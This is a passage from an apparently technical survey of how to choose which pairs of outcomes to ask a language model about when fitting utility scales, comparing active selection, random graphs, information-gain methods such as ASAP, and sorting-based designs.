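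The next table compares the two designs at degree 36 with 20 responses per pair. It uses the resistance calculation and assumes that choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

| Design | Standard error, close neighbours | Standard error, 400 places apart | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active selection with an accurate fit | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.9% |
| Random regular graph | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.4% |

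Active selection does better at both distances because nearly all its pairs are close to even. A response to such a pair carries almost three times as much information as a response to a random pair. A random graph would need almost three times as many responses to match active selection's standard error for close neighbours.

Real models may behave quite differently from this example. Under the example's assumptions, the more popular option in a selected pair would get about 61% of the 20 responses on average, including sampling noise. Mazeika and colleagues report an average of 90.3% for GPT-4o across the edges of its preference graph. If those edges are the selected pairs, there are two possible explanations for the difference. GPT-4o's utilities may span a range roughly ten times as wide as in the example, which would make random pairs even less informative and active selection even more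 useful. Or many pairs with similar fitted utilities may get lopsided answers for reasons specific to the pair, which would make a small fitted difference a poor predictor of closely split answers.

The filters are much less selective on short lists. With 100 outcomes, 4,350 pairs remain unqueried at the start of the second round. If the two conditions are independent, only 2% of these pairs (87) pass, far fewer than the batch of 500, so the program relaxes the filters three times. It then accepts the closest third of pairs and the lowest two thirds of degree sums, so it may compare outcomes up to 19 places apart in a list of 100. A smaller batch would keep the filters more selective but require more rounds of fitting.

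### Crowded and isolated outcomes

Without the degree filter, most comparisons would go to the crowded parts of the scale. Suppose 300 of the 500 outcomes have almost the same utility. They form 44,850 pairs with each other, more than enough to fill the closest 10%, so later rounds would rarely include the other 200 outcomes.

The degree filter counteracts this by favouring outcomes with few comparisons. If those outcomes have too few close partners to fill a batch, the program relaxes both filters and accepts wider gaps, which adds some of the longer links that a band lacks. The random pairs that step 4 allows as a last resort would also help, but the program seldom uses them with 500 outcomes. The only pairs it always chooses without regard to utility are the 500 starting pairs.

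The protection fails for an isolated outcome, because a pair has to pass both filters. Suppose the model puts an asteroid impact two units below the next-worst outcome. In the early rounds, the fit has not yet separated the two, so the asteroid impact gets a few more comparisons. Once the fit has placed it correctly, none of its pairs is among the closest 10%. The program stops querying it, however low its degree, as long as the other outcomes supply enough pairs to fill each batch. The asteroid impact may finish with a handful of opponents, while most outcomes have about 36.

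If an extreme outcome appears in few comparisons, its rank will probably be right, but its distance from the other outcomes will be poorly measured. This matters for any claim about how strongly a model favours or opposes that outcome. The average number of comparisons per outcome (the average degree) can hide this problem, so a study should report the smallest degree as well.

### Close pairs and separate variances

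The procedure selects pairs with similar means, but the model it fits also has a variance for every outcome, and answers about evenly matched outcomes carry no information about the variances. A pair that the model splits 62% to 38% gives only about 9% as much information about the variances as a pair that it splits 94% to 6%.

Half of the 1,000 parameters therefore depend heavily on pairs that the first filter tries to avoid. The starting pairs include some lopsided comparisons, but only two starting pairs are available per outcome. Mazeika and colleagues found that collecting more than 20 responses per pair barely changed the utilities, but that finding is about repeating the same pairs, so it doesn't show that the selected pairs determine the variances well.

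Errors in the variances also affect the means, because the predicted probability depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined standard deviation. Researchers could reserve part of each batch for pairs with a predicted probability of around 90% to 95% or, if they don't need separate variances, remove the conflict by fixing one variance for all outcomes.

### The claimed advantage over random sampling

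The preprint of *Utility Engineering* states that active selection is more accurate than random sampling with the same number of queries. Mazeika and colleagues cite an appendix as evidence, but that appendix describes the procedure and contains no results for random sampling. The NeurIPS version introduces the method without repeating the claim. Its appendix on fitting adds the default settings and the number of pairs, but no comparison with random sampling.

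The claim is plausible, since the calculation above favours active selection. But that calculation assumes an accurate fit and a correct choice model, and it leaves out the separate variances. Even under these favourable assumptions, the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls only from 1.4% to 0.9%. A study that measures accuracy on held-out pairs might not detect such a small difference, even though the standard errors of the utilities differ a lot. The comparison should therefore measure errors in the gaps as well as accuracy.

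A researcher could run this comparison without any new queries by using a study that already asked about every pair, such as Autenrieth's study of 144 teaching scenarios. The researcher would give each selection method only the recorded answers to the pairs it selected. The formula gives 2,064 pairs for 144 outcomes, a fifth of the total. Repeating this from many random starting graphs would show how often active selection does better and by how much. The result would apply only to one model and one kind of outcome, and the filters would need relaxing for a list as short as 144.

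### Single passes and a fixed variance

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (October 2026) uses a design that takes less compute. The study tests grafting, a way of changing what a model believes. The researchers train a model on synthetic documents before its chat training, then add the resulting change in its weights to the finished chat model. They measure preferences to find out whether grafting damages the model less than training the chat model directly.

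They take their list of 500 items and their software from *your model organisms might be fried*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Tan and colleagues. The post found that most models trained to show an unwanted behaviour had much less coherent preferences than the models they were made from.

The elicitation has five rounds, and each of the 500 items gets five partners per round, which makes 12,500 comparisons. Each comparison involves two items, so if no pair repeats, the average degree is 50 and the study covers 10% of all pairs. The paper calls the comparisons adaptive but does not give the rule for choosing partners.

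The researchers run each comparison once, with the two options in random order, and read the probabilities of the two answers directly. They use about a fourteenth of the 179,300 queries in *Utility Engineering*, yet compare each item with more of the others. Using fewer queries matters because the study measures many versions of each model. The fit uses one fixed variance, so it estimates 499 free parameters instead of 998 from the 12,500 comparisons.

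The design has two weaknesses. The first is position bias, because most pairs appear in only one order. Suppose the model adds $b$ to the log-odds of whichever item comes first. Randomizing the order stops this from systematically favouring any item, but it leaves an error of $+b$ or $-b$ in every pair. With degree $d$ and pair-specific deviations of variance $\tau^2$, the variance of a gap is approximately

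$$\frac{2}{d}\left(\tau^2+b^2\right).$$

With the same number of passes, the researchers could compare half as many pairs, each in both orders, and average the log-odds. That would remove the $b^2$ but halve the degree, giving a variance of $4\tau^2/d$. Asking in both orders is better whenever $b$ is larger than $\tau$. With $d = 50$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.14. The researchers note that their confidence intervals do not correct for order effects.

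The second weakness is that the two permitted answers may account for only a small part of the probability. The study measures beliefs in the same way, by asking whether things such as Hogwarts or penicillin are real. For four of its seven question wordings on Qwen3-14B, and five of seven on Llama-3.3-70B, the two answers had a median combined probability below 0.05. When the researchers sampled full replies instead, the results correlated at 0.974 with the original measure, but the differences between real and invented things were usually larger. This may be less of a problem for preference questions that ask for a letter. If it does affect them, the ranking of items would probably still be right, but the size of the utility gaps might not be.

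That would affect the study's main preference measure, the average distance of the predicted choice probabilities from one half, on a scale from 0 to 100. This was 65.3 for the original Qwen3-14B, 33.4 after training the chat model directly and 44.5 after grafting. Such large differences are unlikely to come from sampling error alone. But the confidence intervals treat each model's comparison graph as fixed, so they leave out any effect of the active selection.

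The study also selects comparisons for a second measure, the probability of a preference cycle. It uses 1,000 sets of three items that are consecutive in the fitted ranking. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the probabilities that the model chooses the first item over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. Three independent choices then form a cycle with probability

$$pqr + (1-p)(1-q)(1-r).$$

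The probability of a cycle is 0.25 when the model is indifferent between all three items, as it may well be for close neighbours. Mazeika and colleagues sample sets of three outcomes at random and find cycles less than 1% of the time for the largest models. Three random outcomes usually have very different utilities, so this figure doesn't measure how often cycles occur among close neighbours.

### Asking about every pair

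Two studies avoid the selection problem by using shorter lists. Autenrieth made 102,960 calls to GPT-5.1, five in each order for every pair of scenarios. The default budget in *Utility Engineering* would have required 41,280 responses for the same list. Autenrieth's study used about two and a half times as many, but its data cover every pair, and no earlier fit influenced the choice of pairs.

A panel of experts helped to draw up 48 teaching principles, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. This deliberately spreads the scenarios along the scale, so many of the pairs are lopsided. An active procedure would have skipped many of these pairs, which account for a large part of the extra comparisons.

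Chawla and colleagues had a stronger reason to query every pair, because they wanted to test whether any single ordering could explain the choices. Their test ranks the items by their average win rate against all the others, then examines sets of three items, using the choice probabilities for all three pairs in each set. Fifty items form 19,600 such sets. If the researchers had drawn 7.2% of the pairs at random, they would have had all three pairs for only about seven sets.

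Active selection would have produced more sets of three items with all three pairs compared, but mostly among items with similar fitted utilities. The researchers could not have used those sets to test whether the model's choices also fail to fit a single ordering when utilities are far apart. The complete design also let them ask about every pair under each wording and order. They replaced the letters A and B with random identifiers so that a preference for one label could not build up across questions.

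*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* falls between these designs. It selects pairs actively within several separate domains and uses a few thousand prompts or more for each fit. It sets aside 5% of the pairs before selection. Its lists are about as long as Autenrieth's, so it could have queried every pair once in each order with about 18,000 to 28,000 prompts per fit.

| Study | Outcomes | Pairs queried | Responses per pair | Selection rule |
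|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 | 8,965 (7.2%) | 20, ten in each order | Random graph of degree 2, then small fitted differences and low degrees |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | 136–168 per domain | Not stated; 3,542–13,572 prompts per fit | Both orders; number of repeats not stated | Active, from 95% of the pairs |
| *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* | 500 | Up to 12,500 (10%) | One pass in a random order, reading probabilities | Five rounds of five partners per item, chosen adaptively |
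| Autenrieth | 144 | 10,296 (all) | 10, five in each order | Every pair |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 per task | 1,225 (all) | One or more samples for each of four wordings in both orders | Every pair |

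## Choosing pairs by expected information or by sorting

The percentile filter of Mazeika and colleagues selects pairs with similar fitted means, regardless of how precisely the fit has estimated those means, although the separate filter on degree partly makes up for this. Two other methods use the answers more fully. In one, the researcher calculates how informative each possible question would be and asks the most informative ones. In the other, the researcher sorts the outcomes with an ordinary sorting algorithm and fits utilities to the comparisons the algorithm made.

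### The expected value of a question

To calculate how much information a question is expected to provide, the researcher needs a probability distribution over the utilities instead of a single best fit. Before any answers, each outcome's utility might have a normal distribution with mean zero. Each answer shifts the distribution over the utilities and usually narrows it.

For each candidate pair, a program imagines both possible answers, updates the distribution for each, and measures how far it has moved. It then averages the two results, weighting each by the predicted chance of that answer:

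$$G_{xy} = P(x \succ y)\,D(q_{x\succ y}\,\|\,q) + P(y \succ x)\,D(q_{y\succ x}\,\|\,q).$$

Here $q$ is the current distribution, $q_{x\succ y}$ is the distribution after the model chooses $x$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. $G_{xy}$ is the expected information gain, which equals the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The researcher asks the model to compare the pair with the largest gain.

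An answer depends only on the gap between two utilities, so the gain depends only on what the researcher already knows about that gap. If the distribution is roughly normal, the gain in bits from $n$ responses is approximately

$$G_{xy} \approx \tfrac12\log_2\big(1 + n\,p(1-p)\,v\big),$$

where $v$ is the current variance of the gap and $p(1-p)$ is the Fisher information of one response. A question is valuable if the model's answer is hard to predict and the gap is still poorly known. Looking for near-ties takes only the first of these into account.

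### One step with three outcomes

Suppose the researcher has compared the horse and the kayak with many other outcomes but has just added the new species. The horse has a mean utility of 0.1 and the kayak 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The new species has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, the three uncertainties are independent.

| Pair | Gap between means | Variance of the gap | Split at the current means | Gain, 1 response | Gain, 20 responses |
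|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horse and kayak | 0.1 | 0.08 | 52–48 | 0.014 bits | 0.24 bits |
| New species and horse | 0.9 | 1.04 | 71–29 | 0.14 bits | 1.20 bits |
| New species and kayak | 1.0 | 1.04 | 73–27 | 0.13 bits | 1.17 bits |

A rule that selects near-ties would choose the horse and the kayak, but one response about the new species and the horse provides about ten times as much expected information. With 20 responses per pair, the new species and the horse still provide five times as much.

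The reason becomes clear after updating the distribution for each answer. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, give an approximate formula for this. Let $m$ be the mean of the winner's utility minus the loser's before the answer, $s = \sqrt{v+8/\pi}$, $u = m/s$ and $\beta = \varphi(u)/\Phi(u)$. The new mean and variance of the gap are

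$$m + \frac{\beta v}{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v - \frac{\beta(\beta+u)\,v^2}{s^2}.$$

The estimated gap between the horse and the kayak rises from 0.10 to 0.14 if the model chooses the horse, and falls to 0.06 if it chooses the kayak. Either way, the gap's standard deviation falls only from 0.283 to 0.280. The estimated gap between the new species and the horse is 0.9 in the new species' favor, with a standard deviation of 1.02. If the model chooses the new species, the estimate rises to 1.19 and the standard deviation falls to 0.94. If it chooses the horse, they fall to 0.28 and 0.91.

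Both pairs with the new species have high expected gains in the table, but they supply much of the same information. Twenty responses comparing the species with the horse would reduce the variance of its utility from 1 to about 0.22, so a second set comparing it with the kayak would add much less than 1.17 bits. A program that fills a batch with the 500 pairs that have the highest gains may therefore use all of it on a few poorly measured outcomes.

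### Choosing for a particular purpose

The gain counts information about every utility equally, but a researcher may want only a correct ranking. Jayasinghe and colleagues therefore test three rules based on the knowledge gradient, the expected improvement in a chosen measure after one more answer. The three measures are how much the ranking would change, how uncertain each outcome's rank is, and how far apart the estimates are relative to their uncertainty.

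In Jayasinghe and colleagues' simulations, choosing the pair whose answer was most uncertain gave the best ranking at low to moderate noise, ahead of all these rules. At the highest noise levels, the rule based on separating the estimates did better. Replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses had little effect on the rankings from active selection at moderate noise.

They also prove that, under active selection, the distribution converges to the true utilities if every pair keeps receiving a positive share of the comparisons. A program can ensure this by choosing some pairs at random. But the proof keeps the number of outcomes fixed while the number of comparisons grows without limit, so it guarantees little for a study that queries 7% of its pairs.

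### ASAP

In *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020) present ASAP, a procedure that uses expected information gain to choose whole batches of pairs. They designed it for experiments in which people judge image and video quality. ASAP uses a Thurstonian model with the same noise for every item.

Earlier programs usually saved time by updating only the two items in the imagined comparison, which misses the effect on other items. If the kayak has already been compared with the horse many times and then loses to the new species, the estimated gap between the new species and the horse also changes. ASAP therefore recomputes the estimates for all items after each imagined answer, using every comparison collected so far.

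It does this by approximate message passing. The program represents the utilities and the comparisons as nodes in a network. From each comparison, it passes a normal curve to each of the two utilities, summarizing what the answer implies about that utility. It then combines the curves that reach each utility, and repeats the exchange until the estimates settle. TrueSkill, the system that rates players on Xbox Live, works similarly.

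With 500 outcomes, simulating both possible answers for every pair would take 249,500 updates per batch. ASAP skips many pairs whose answers are predictable. It evaluates each pair with a chance proportional to the predicted probability of the less likely answer, scaled so that every outcome has at least one pair that is certain to be evaluated. This reduces computation by up to 80%.

In the last step, ASAP selects a batch of pairs that forms a spanning tree, which is a set of $N-1$ pairs that connects all $N$ outcomes without forming a cycle. It gives each pair a weight of $1/G_{xy}$ and chooses the spanning tree with the lowest total weight. This idea comes from *Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018), which switches between the single best pair and a spanning tree depending on the budget.

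A study of 500 outcomes would query 499 pairs per batch. The first batch would connect all the outcomes, whereas the degree-2 starting graph in *Utility Engineering* is seldom connected. The tree also includes every outcome in every batch, even an isolated one such as an asteroid impact with a utility far below the rest. After 17 batches, each outcome would have been in at least 17 comparisons, although some may repeat the same pair.

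Every pair has the same expected gain before there are any answers, so if a program breaks ties by list order, its first tree could be a star centred on the first outcome. Shuffling the pairs beforehand avoids this.

### How accurate ASAP is

Mikhailiuk and colleagues first simulated 20 items with utilities drawn from a narrow, medium or wide range. By their formula, the best item would beat the worst about three quarters of the time in the narrow range and more than 99.9% of the time in the medium range. They compared ASAP with seven other methods, including Quicksort, a Swiss-system tournament, TrueSkill's matchmaking rule and Hybrid-MST, using 100 simulations each.

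ASAP had the smallest error in the utilities in all three ranges. Every method based on information gain also beat Quicksort and the Swiss system on this measure. For rankings, information-based methods had no clear advantage over sorting. Without the spanning tree, ASAP compared some items much more often than others, and its results got worse as the number of comparisons grew.

The tests on real data used complete sets of human judgments of images and videos. The program drew each answer from the choices people had made about that pair, so the answers did not have to follow the Thurstonian model. ASAP again did best, and it also beat a version of itself that updated only the two compared items. This supports the claim that the full update is worth the extra computation.

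In a simulation with 200 items from the medium range, ASAP needed 7,065 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.15, compared with 10,550 for Hybrid-MST. At five seconds per human judgment, that saves almost five hours. Mikhailiuk and colleagues did not include random pairs in their comparison, so their results show that ASAP is better than other active methods, but not how much it saves over a random regular graph.

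### Selecting pairs by sorting

Maystre and Grossglauser (2017), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, propose a method that needs no distribution over utilities. It uses Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm:

1. Choose one outcome at random as the pivot.
2. Compare every other outcome with the pivot.
3. Put the outcomes that lost to the pivot in one group and those that beat it in another.
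4. Repeat the procedure inside each group until every group has at most one outcome.

The researcher keeps all the comparisons and throws away the ranking. The program then sorts the whole list again with new random pivots, and repeats this until the budget runs out, even if the last sort is unfinished. The sorts do not use the Bradley–Terry model, so the researcher fits it only once, at the end, to all the comparisons together.

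If the answers are consistent, one sort of 500 outcomes takes about 4,800 comparisons on average. The 8,965 pairs in *Utility Engineering* would be enough for almost two sorts.

Quicksort produces a useful mixture of comparisons. The first pivot is compared with every other outcome, which connects the graph and includes pairs that are far apart in utility. Later pivots are compared with smaller and smaller groups of outcomes that are close in utility. Any two outcomes next to each other in the final ranking have been compared directly, because no other outcome lies between them that could have split them into different groups. However, the number of comparisons per outcome is very uneven, with 499 for the first pivot and about 19 for the average outcome.

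One sort is never enough for a maximum likelihood fit if each comparison gets a single response. Quicksort places each outcome above or below the pivot according to the answer, so every answer agrees with the final ranking, even if the model answered at random. The top outcome never loses a comparison, so Ford's condition fails and no finite utilities maximize the likelihood. Answers that contradict the ranking can appear only in later sorts. Until they do, the researcher needs a penalty, several responses per comparison or token probabilities.

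### The guarantee for Quicksort

Maystre and Grossglauser measure the quality of a ranking by its displacement, which is the sum of how many places each outcome is from its true rank. They assume that choices follow Bradley–Terry and that the utility gaps between neighbouring outcomes are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$. This is nearly the same as spreading the utilities at random over a range of $(N+1)/\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is large, the utilities are close together and the answers are noisy.

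Under these conditions, with high probability, one sort leaves a total displacement of at most order $\lambda^2 N$ and misplaces no outcome by more than order $\lambda \log N$ places. The average displacement per outcome therefore doesn't grow with the length of the list. No method that compares each pair at most once can get the total displacement below order $N$, because some neighbours are so close that one answer often puts them in the wrong order.

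The proof relies on the fact that the displacement is at most twice the sum of the distances in rank between the outcomes in each wrong answer. A wrong answer about two neighbours adds at most two places, while one about outcomes 100 places apart can add 200. Under Bradley–Terry, mistakes between distant outcomes are rare, so most mistakes add little displacement.

A second theorem shows that after on the order of $\lambda^2 \log^5 N$ repeated sorts, a majority vote over the rankings puts all but a vanishing share of outcomes in exactly the right place. This takes on the order of $\lambda^2 N \log^6 N$ comparisons, whereas random pairs require at least on the order of $N^2$.

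These guarantees hold for long lists with a fixed $\lambda$, and they are of little use for 500 outcomes spread over 10 units of log-odds. In that case $\lambda$ is about 50, so $\lambda^2$ is 2,500, more than the number of outcomes. The number of sorts in the second theorem would be over 20 million before multiplying by a constant. Evidence for repeated sorting in a study of this size has to come from experiments.

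### Active selection against random pairs

Maystre and Grossglauser compared two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, with random pairs, two rules based on information gain, and uncertainty sampling, which chooses the two outcomes with the closest fitted utilities. They measured only displacement, so their results apply to rankings and not to the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

The first simulation had 200 items spread over about 40 units of log-odds. All the active methods produced much better rankings than random pairs for the same number of comparisons. The information-based rules did best, uncertainty sampling was almost as good, and sorting was slightly worse. Across simulations with different noise levels, active selection helped more when the noise was low.

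The second test used 225,000 comparisons derived from 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, covering 100 types. Once the first sort was complete, after just under 1,000 comparisons, sorting did as well as the information-based rules. Uncertainty sampling became less competitive as the number of comparisons grew, because it concentrated on a small set of pairs whose items were hard to tell apart.

The largest test used 6,120 animated images, with answers simulated from utilities fitted to real judgments of how happy each image looked. After a million comparisons, random pairs gave a displacement 14% larger than Quicksort did and 23% larger than Mergesort did. Random sampling needed about twice as many comparisons as Mergesort to reach the same displacement.

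The same test included a version of uncertainty sampling that takes little computation because it compares each image only with its nearest neighbours in the current ranking. Its displacement was more than five times that of random pairs. Narrow bands are weak at long distances, and this is an extreme case. The percentile filter in *Utility Engineering* is much less prone to this problem because it draws at random from at least a tenth of all unqueried pairs.

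The methods also differ greatly in computing time. The table shows how long Maystre and Grossglauser's programs took to choose one more pair on a 12-core server.

| Rule | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random pairs or sorting | under 0.00001 s | under 0.00001 s | under 0.00001 s |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 11 s |
| Expected fall in entropy | 0.3 s | 40 s | over 10 hours |
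| Expected divergence, updating the compared pair | 0.9 s | 71 s | over 10 hours |

A language model study with 500 outcomes can choose pairs in batches, which makes this computing time less of a concern. The times are for choosing one pair, but nearly all the computation goes into estimating the distribution, which is needed only once per batch. Even at a minute per batch, 17 batches would take 17 minutes. The approximate gain formula is faster still, since inverting the graph Laplacian once gives the variance of every gap.

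### When active selection is worth the trouble

The benefit of choosing closer pairs depends mainly on how far apart the utilities are. If they are spread evenly over $R$ units of log-odds, a response to a random pair carries $(2/R^2)\ln\cosh(R/2)$ of information on average, while a response to a tied pair carries 0.25. The ratio of these two values is a rough guide to how many responses a researcher can save.

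| Spread of utilities | Chance that the best beats the worst | Information in a tied pair relative to a random pair |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.7 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.9 |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 25 |

With a spread of 2 units or less, a random regular graph is close to the best possible design. Mikhailiuk and colleagues' results agree with this, because ASAP compared all pairs about equally often when the range was narrow. At 10 units, a better design saves a useful number of comparisons, and at 40 it saves many. Maystre and Grossglauser's experiments used spreads wide enough to favour such designs, since even their noisiest simulation spread 200 items over about 20 units.

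The saving also depends on the researcher's aim. Active selection reduces the standard errors much more than it improves the ranking of the outcomes, so a researcher who only wants to separate the top third from the bottom third gains almost nothing. Someone estimating exchange rates benefits much more. For them, information gain is a better choice than sorting, because Quicksort produced larger errors in the utilities in Mikhailiuk and colleagues' simulations.

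Choosing pairs carefully can help only a little when the budget is very small, because the first pairs must be chosen before there are any answers to draw on. Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, using the language model Flan-T5-XL as the judge. The task was to find the ten most relevant of 100 documents, starting from a keyword search. Their best active method runs small tournaments among likely winners. They scored the top ten with a standard measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 100.

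| Calls to the model | Active tournaments | Best sorting algorithm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 30.1 | 55.9 (Quicksort) |
| 300 | 66.1 | 56.4 (BubbleSort) |
| 500 | 67.0 | 68.2 (HeapSort) |

Each pair in this table took two calls, one in each order. When the researchers instead asked about each pair once, in a random order, the tournaments scored 61.4 after only 100 calls and 68.0 after 250. Reversing the order of the documents changed the preferred one in 20.6% of pairs, but the benefit of covering twice as many pairs outweighed the extra noise. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues fit no utilities and include no random pairs, so their experiment supports choosing pairs adaptively to find a top ten but doesn't measure the gain when fitting a full utility scale.

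### Asking in parallel

A person usually judges one pair at a time, but a language model can answer hundreds of prompts at once. Waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair would make a study of 9,000 pairs extremely slow, so researchers need methods that choose pairs in large batches.

A fixed random design doesn't require waiting for earlier results. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a method for choosing among a model's own candidate answers, compares each candidate with four random others, runs all the comparisons in parallel and fits a Bradley–Terry model. It then keeps the top quarter and discards the bottom quarter, which requires only a rough ranking. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for searching mathematical texts, uses Swiss-style rounds. After a random first round, it pairs each candidate with a new opponent that has a similar number of wins, so all the comparisons in a round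 can run in parallel.

Much of quicksort can also run in parallel. *Likert or Not* (2025) notes that a model can judge separate batches of documents against the same pivots at the same time, although many providers limit the number of simultaneous requests. The groups on either side of the pivot can also be sorted at the same time. With 500 outcomes, one sort takes around 20 successive rounds, close to the 17 rounds of active selection in *Utility Engineering*. Repeated sorts don't depend on each other, so several can run in the same 20 rounds.

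*Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) measures the efficiency of sorting algorithms by counting calls to the language model instead of comparisons. It finds that batching prompts and storing earlier answers can make classically optimal algorithms less efficient than others.

### Answers that hardly vary

A model that nearly always gives the same answer to the same question has, in effect, a very wide spread of utilities. This favours active selection, since the answers to most random pairs are predictable. If the answers are also consistent with each other, a single sort finds the full order of 500 outcomes with about 4,800 responses. But further sorts only confirm that order, and the sizes of the gaps between utilities remain undetermined.

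Language models' choices are not fully consistent. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, asked GPT-4o to compare ten answers to the same question, and found at least one preference cycle in 64% of programming cases and 38% of mathematics cases. The problem for sorting is smaller than these rates suggest. Ten answers form 120 sets of three, and random choices would make about 30 of those sets cycles, but a single cycle is enough for a case to count. The ten answers also came from one model, so many were probably similar in quality, and when a sorting algorithm relies on a mistaken comparison between close neighbours, it does little damage to the final order.

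A stable but odd preference between distant outcomes does more damage. If the model always prefers a mug to a particular pivot that ranks far above it, Quicksort puts the mug in the wrong group and compares it with much better outcomes for the rest of that sort. The results of those comparisons are predictable, so most of them add little information. Pooling the answers and sorting again with other pivots limits the harm.

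Information gain has a different problem with such answers, because it treats repeats as independent evidence. Suppose again that the log-odds of each pair differ from the gap in utilities by a fixed amount with variance $\tau^2$. The gain from $n$ responses to a new pair is then approximately

$$G_{xy} \approx \tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{v}{\tau^2 + 1/(n\,p(1-p))}\right).$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, 20 responses about the new species and the horse provide 0.82 bits instead of 1.20. Each further repeat adds less, so a program using the original formula may keep choosing a pair even when more responses would add almost no information. A simple fix is to allow each pair into only one batch, as *Utility Engineering* does.

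The formula also suggests that active selection may not be worthwhile when researchers can read token probabilities. Reading them removes the sampling error, and the gain becomes $\tfrac12\log_2(1+v/\tau^2)$, which doesn't depend on $p$. A lopsided pair is then as informative as an even one, provided the researcher fits the log-odds directly and the deviations are no larger for lopsided pairs. In a random regular graph, $v$ is nearly the same for all unqueried pairs, so there is little to gain from choosing between them. If extreme probabilities are less reliable, some preference for closer pairs would still help. The grafting study that chose 12,500 comparisons adaptively read the probabilities directly, so it might have done almost as well with 50 random partners for each item.

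## Using similarities between outcomes to ask fewer questions

With both random and active designs, researchers usually estimate a separate utility for each outcome. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000", but a fit with separate utilities doesn't use the fact that both are amounts of money. If the utility of money follows a regular curve, comparisons between some amounts help predict choices between others, so researchers can ask fewer questions.

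### Utility as a function of features

Suppose the researcher describes each outcome $o$ by a list $x_o$ of $K$ numbers, called features, and assumes that its utility is a weighted sum of them:

$$u_o = \theta^{\top}x_o = \theta_1x_{o1}+\dots+\theta_Kx_{oK}.$$

The fit now estimates the $K$ weights in $\theta$ instead of $N$ utilities. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ are the weighted sum of the differences in their features, so we can still fit the model with ordinary logistic regression.

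The simplest feature is a quantity. If the utility of money is 0.4 times the natural logarithm of the amount, the model chooses $1,000 over $100 72% of the time and $500,000 over $10 99% of the time. Comparing any two amounts improves the estimate of the weight (0.4 here), which improves the predictions for all other amounts. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate utility to each quantity of a good, then fitted logarithmic exchange-rate curves to those utilities. Fitting the curves directly to the choices would reduce the number of free parameters from 99 to 19 for ten goods in ten quantities each.

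A feature can also mark a category, with 1 for outcomes that belong to it and 0 for the rest. The post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* sorted tasks into 12 topics and found that the model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests, so the topic alone predicts many choices. Researchers can also take features from a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a description so that similar texts get similar numbers. Or they can use the activations of the model under study, which are the numbers it computes internally while reading the outcome.

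### A count for 500 outcomes and 20 features

Fitting a separate utility for each of 500 outcomes takes at least 499 pairs, because the comparison graph has to be connected. Fitting weights for 20 features can take as few as 20 pairs, if the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent, and the graph doesn't have to be connected. If a researcher compares gifts only with gifts and events only with events, features that vary within both groups still place the groups on one scale. But these comparisons can't determine the weight of a feature that marks events, because it never varies within a pair.

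The number of responses needed for a given precision falls in a similar way. Let $z$ be the difference in features between two outcomes. The information about the weights is the matrix

$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} n\,p(1-p)\,zz^{\top},$$

and the variance of a fitted gap is approximately $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$. If the researcher spreads $M$ responses over random pairs and the average information per response is $\bar I$, this variance averages about $K/(M\bar I)$. For separate utilities, the planning rule in the same notation is $N/(M\bar I)$. The number of features has taken the place of the number of outcomes.

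The table shows the total number of responses needed for a standard error of 0.1 with $\bar I = 0.2$.

| Outcomes | Separate utilities | 20 features |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 250,000 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,500,000 | 10,000 |

For 500 outcomes, the features reduce the responses by a factor of 25. This assumes that the 20 features determine the utilities completely. Suppose instead that each outcome also has a leftover part of its own, with standard deviation $\omega$, that the features miss. The average squared error of a gap is then about

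$$2\omega^2+\frac{K}{M\bar I},$$

and more responses reduce only the second term. With $\omega = 0.5$, separate utilities become more accurate than the feature model after about 4,800 responses. With $\omega = 0.1$, this takes about 120,000. At the 179,300 responses that Mazeika and colleagues collected per model, 20 features would give more accurate gaps only if $\omega$ were below about 0.08.

### Adding a correction for each outcome

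A researcher can keep most of the early benefit of features without accepting this permanent error. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, propose a hybrid model that adds a correction $\zeta_o$ to each outcome:

$$u_o = \theta^{\top}x_o + \zeta_o.$$

Without a further restriction, the answers don't determine the weights and corrections separately, because changes in the corrections could offset any change in the weights. Bergström and colleagues therefore use a ridge penalty, which keeps the corrections small unless the answers support larger ones.

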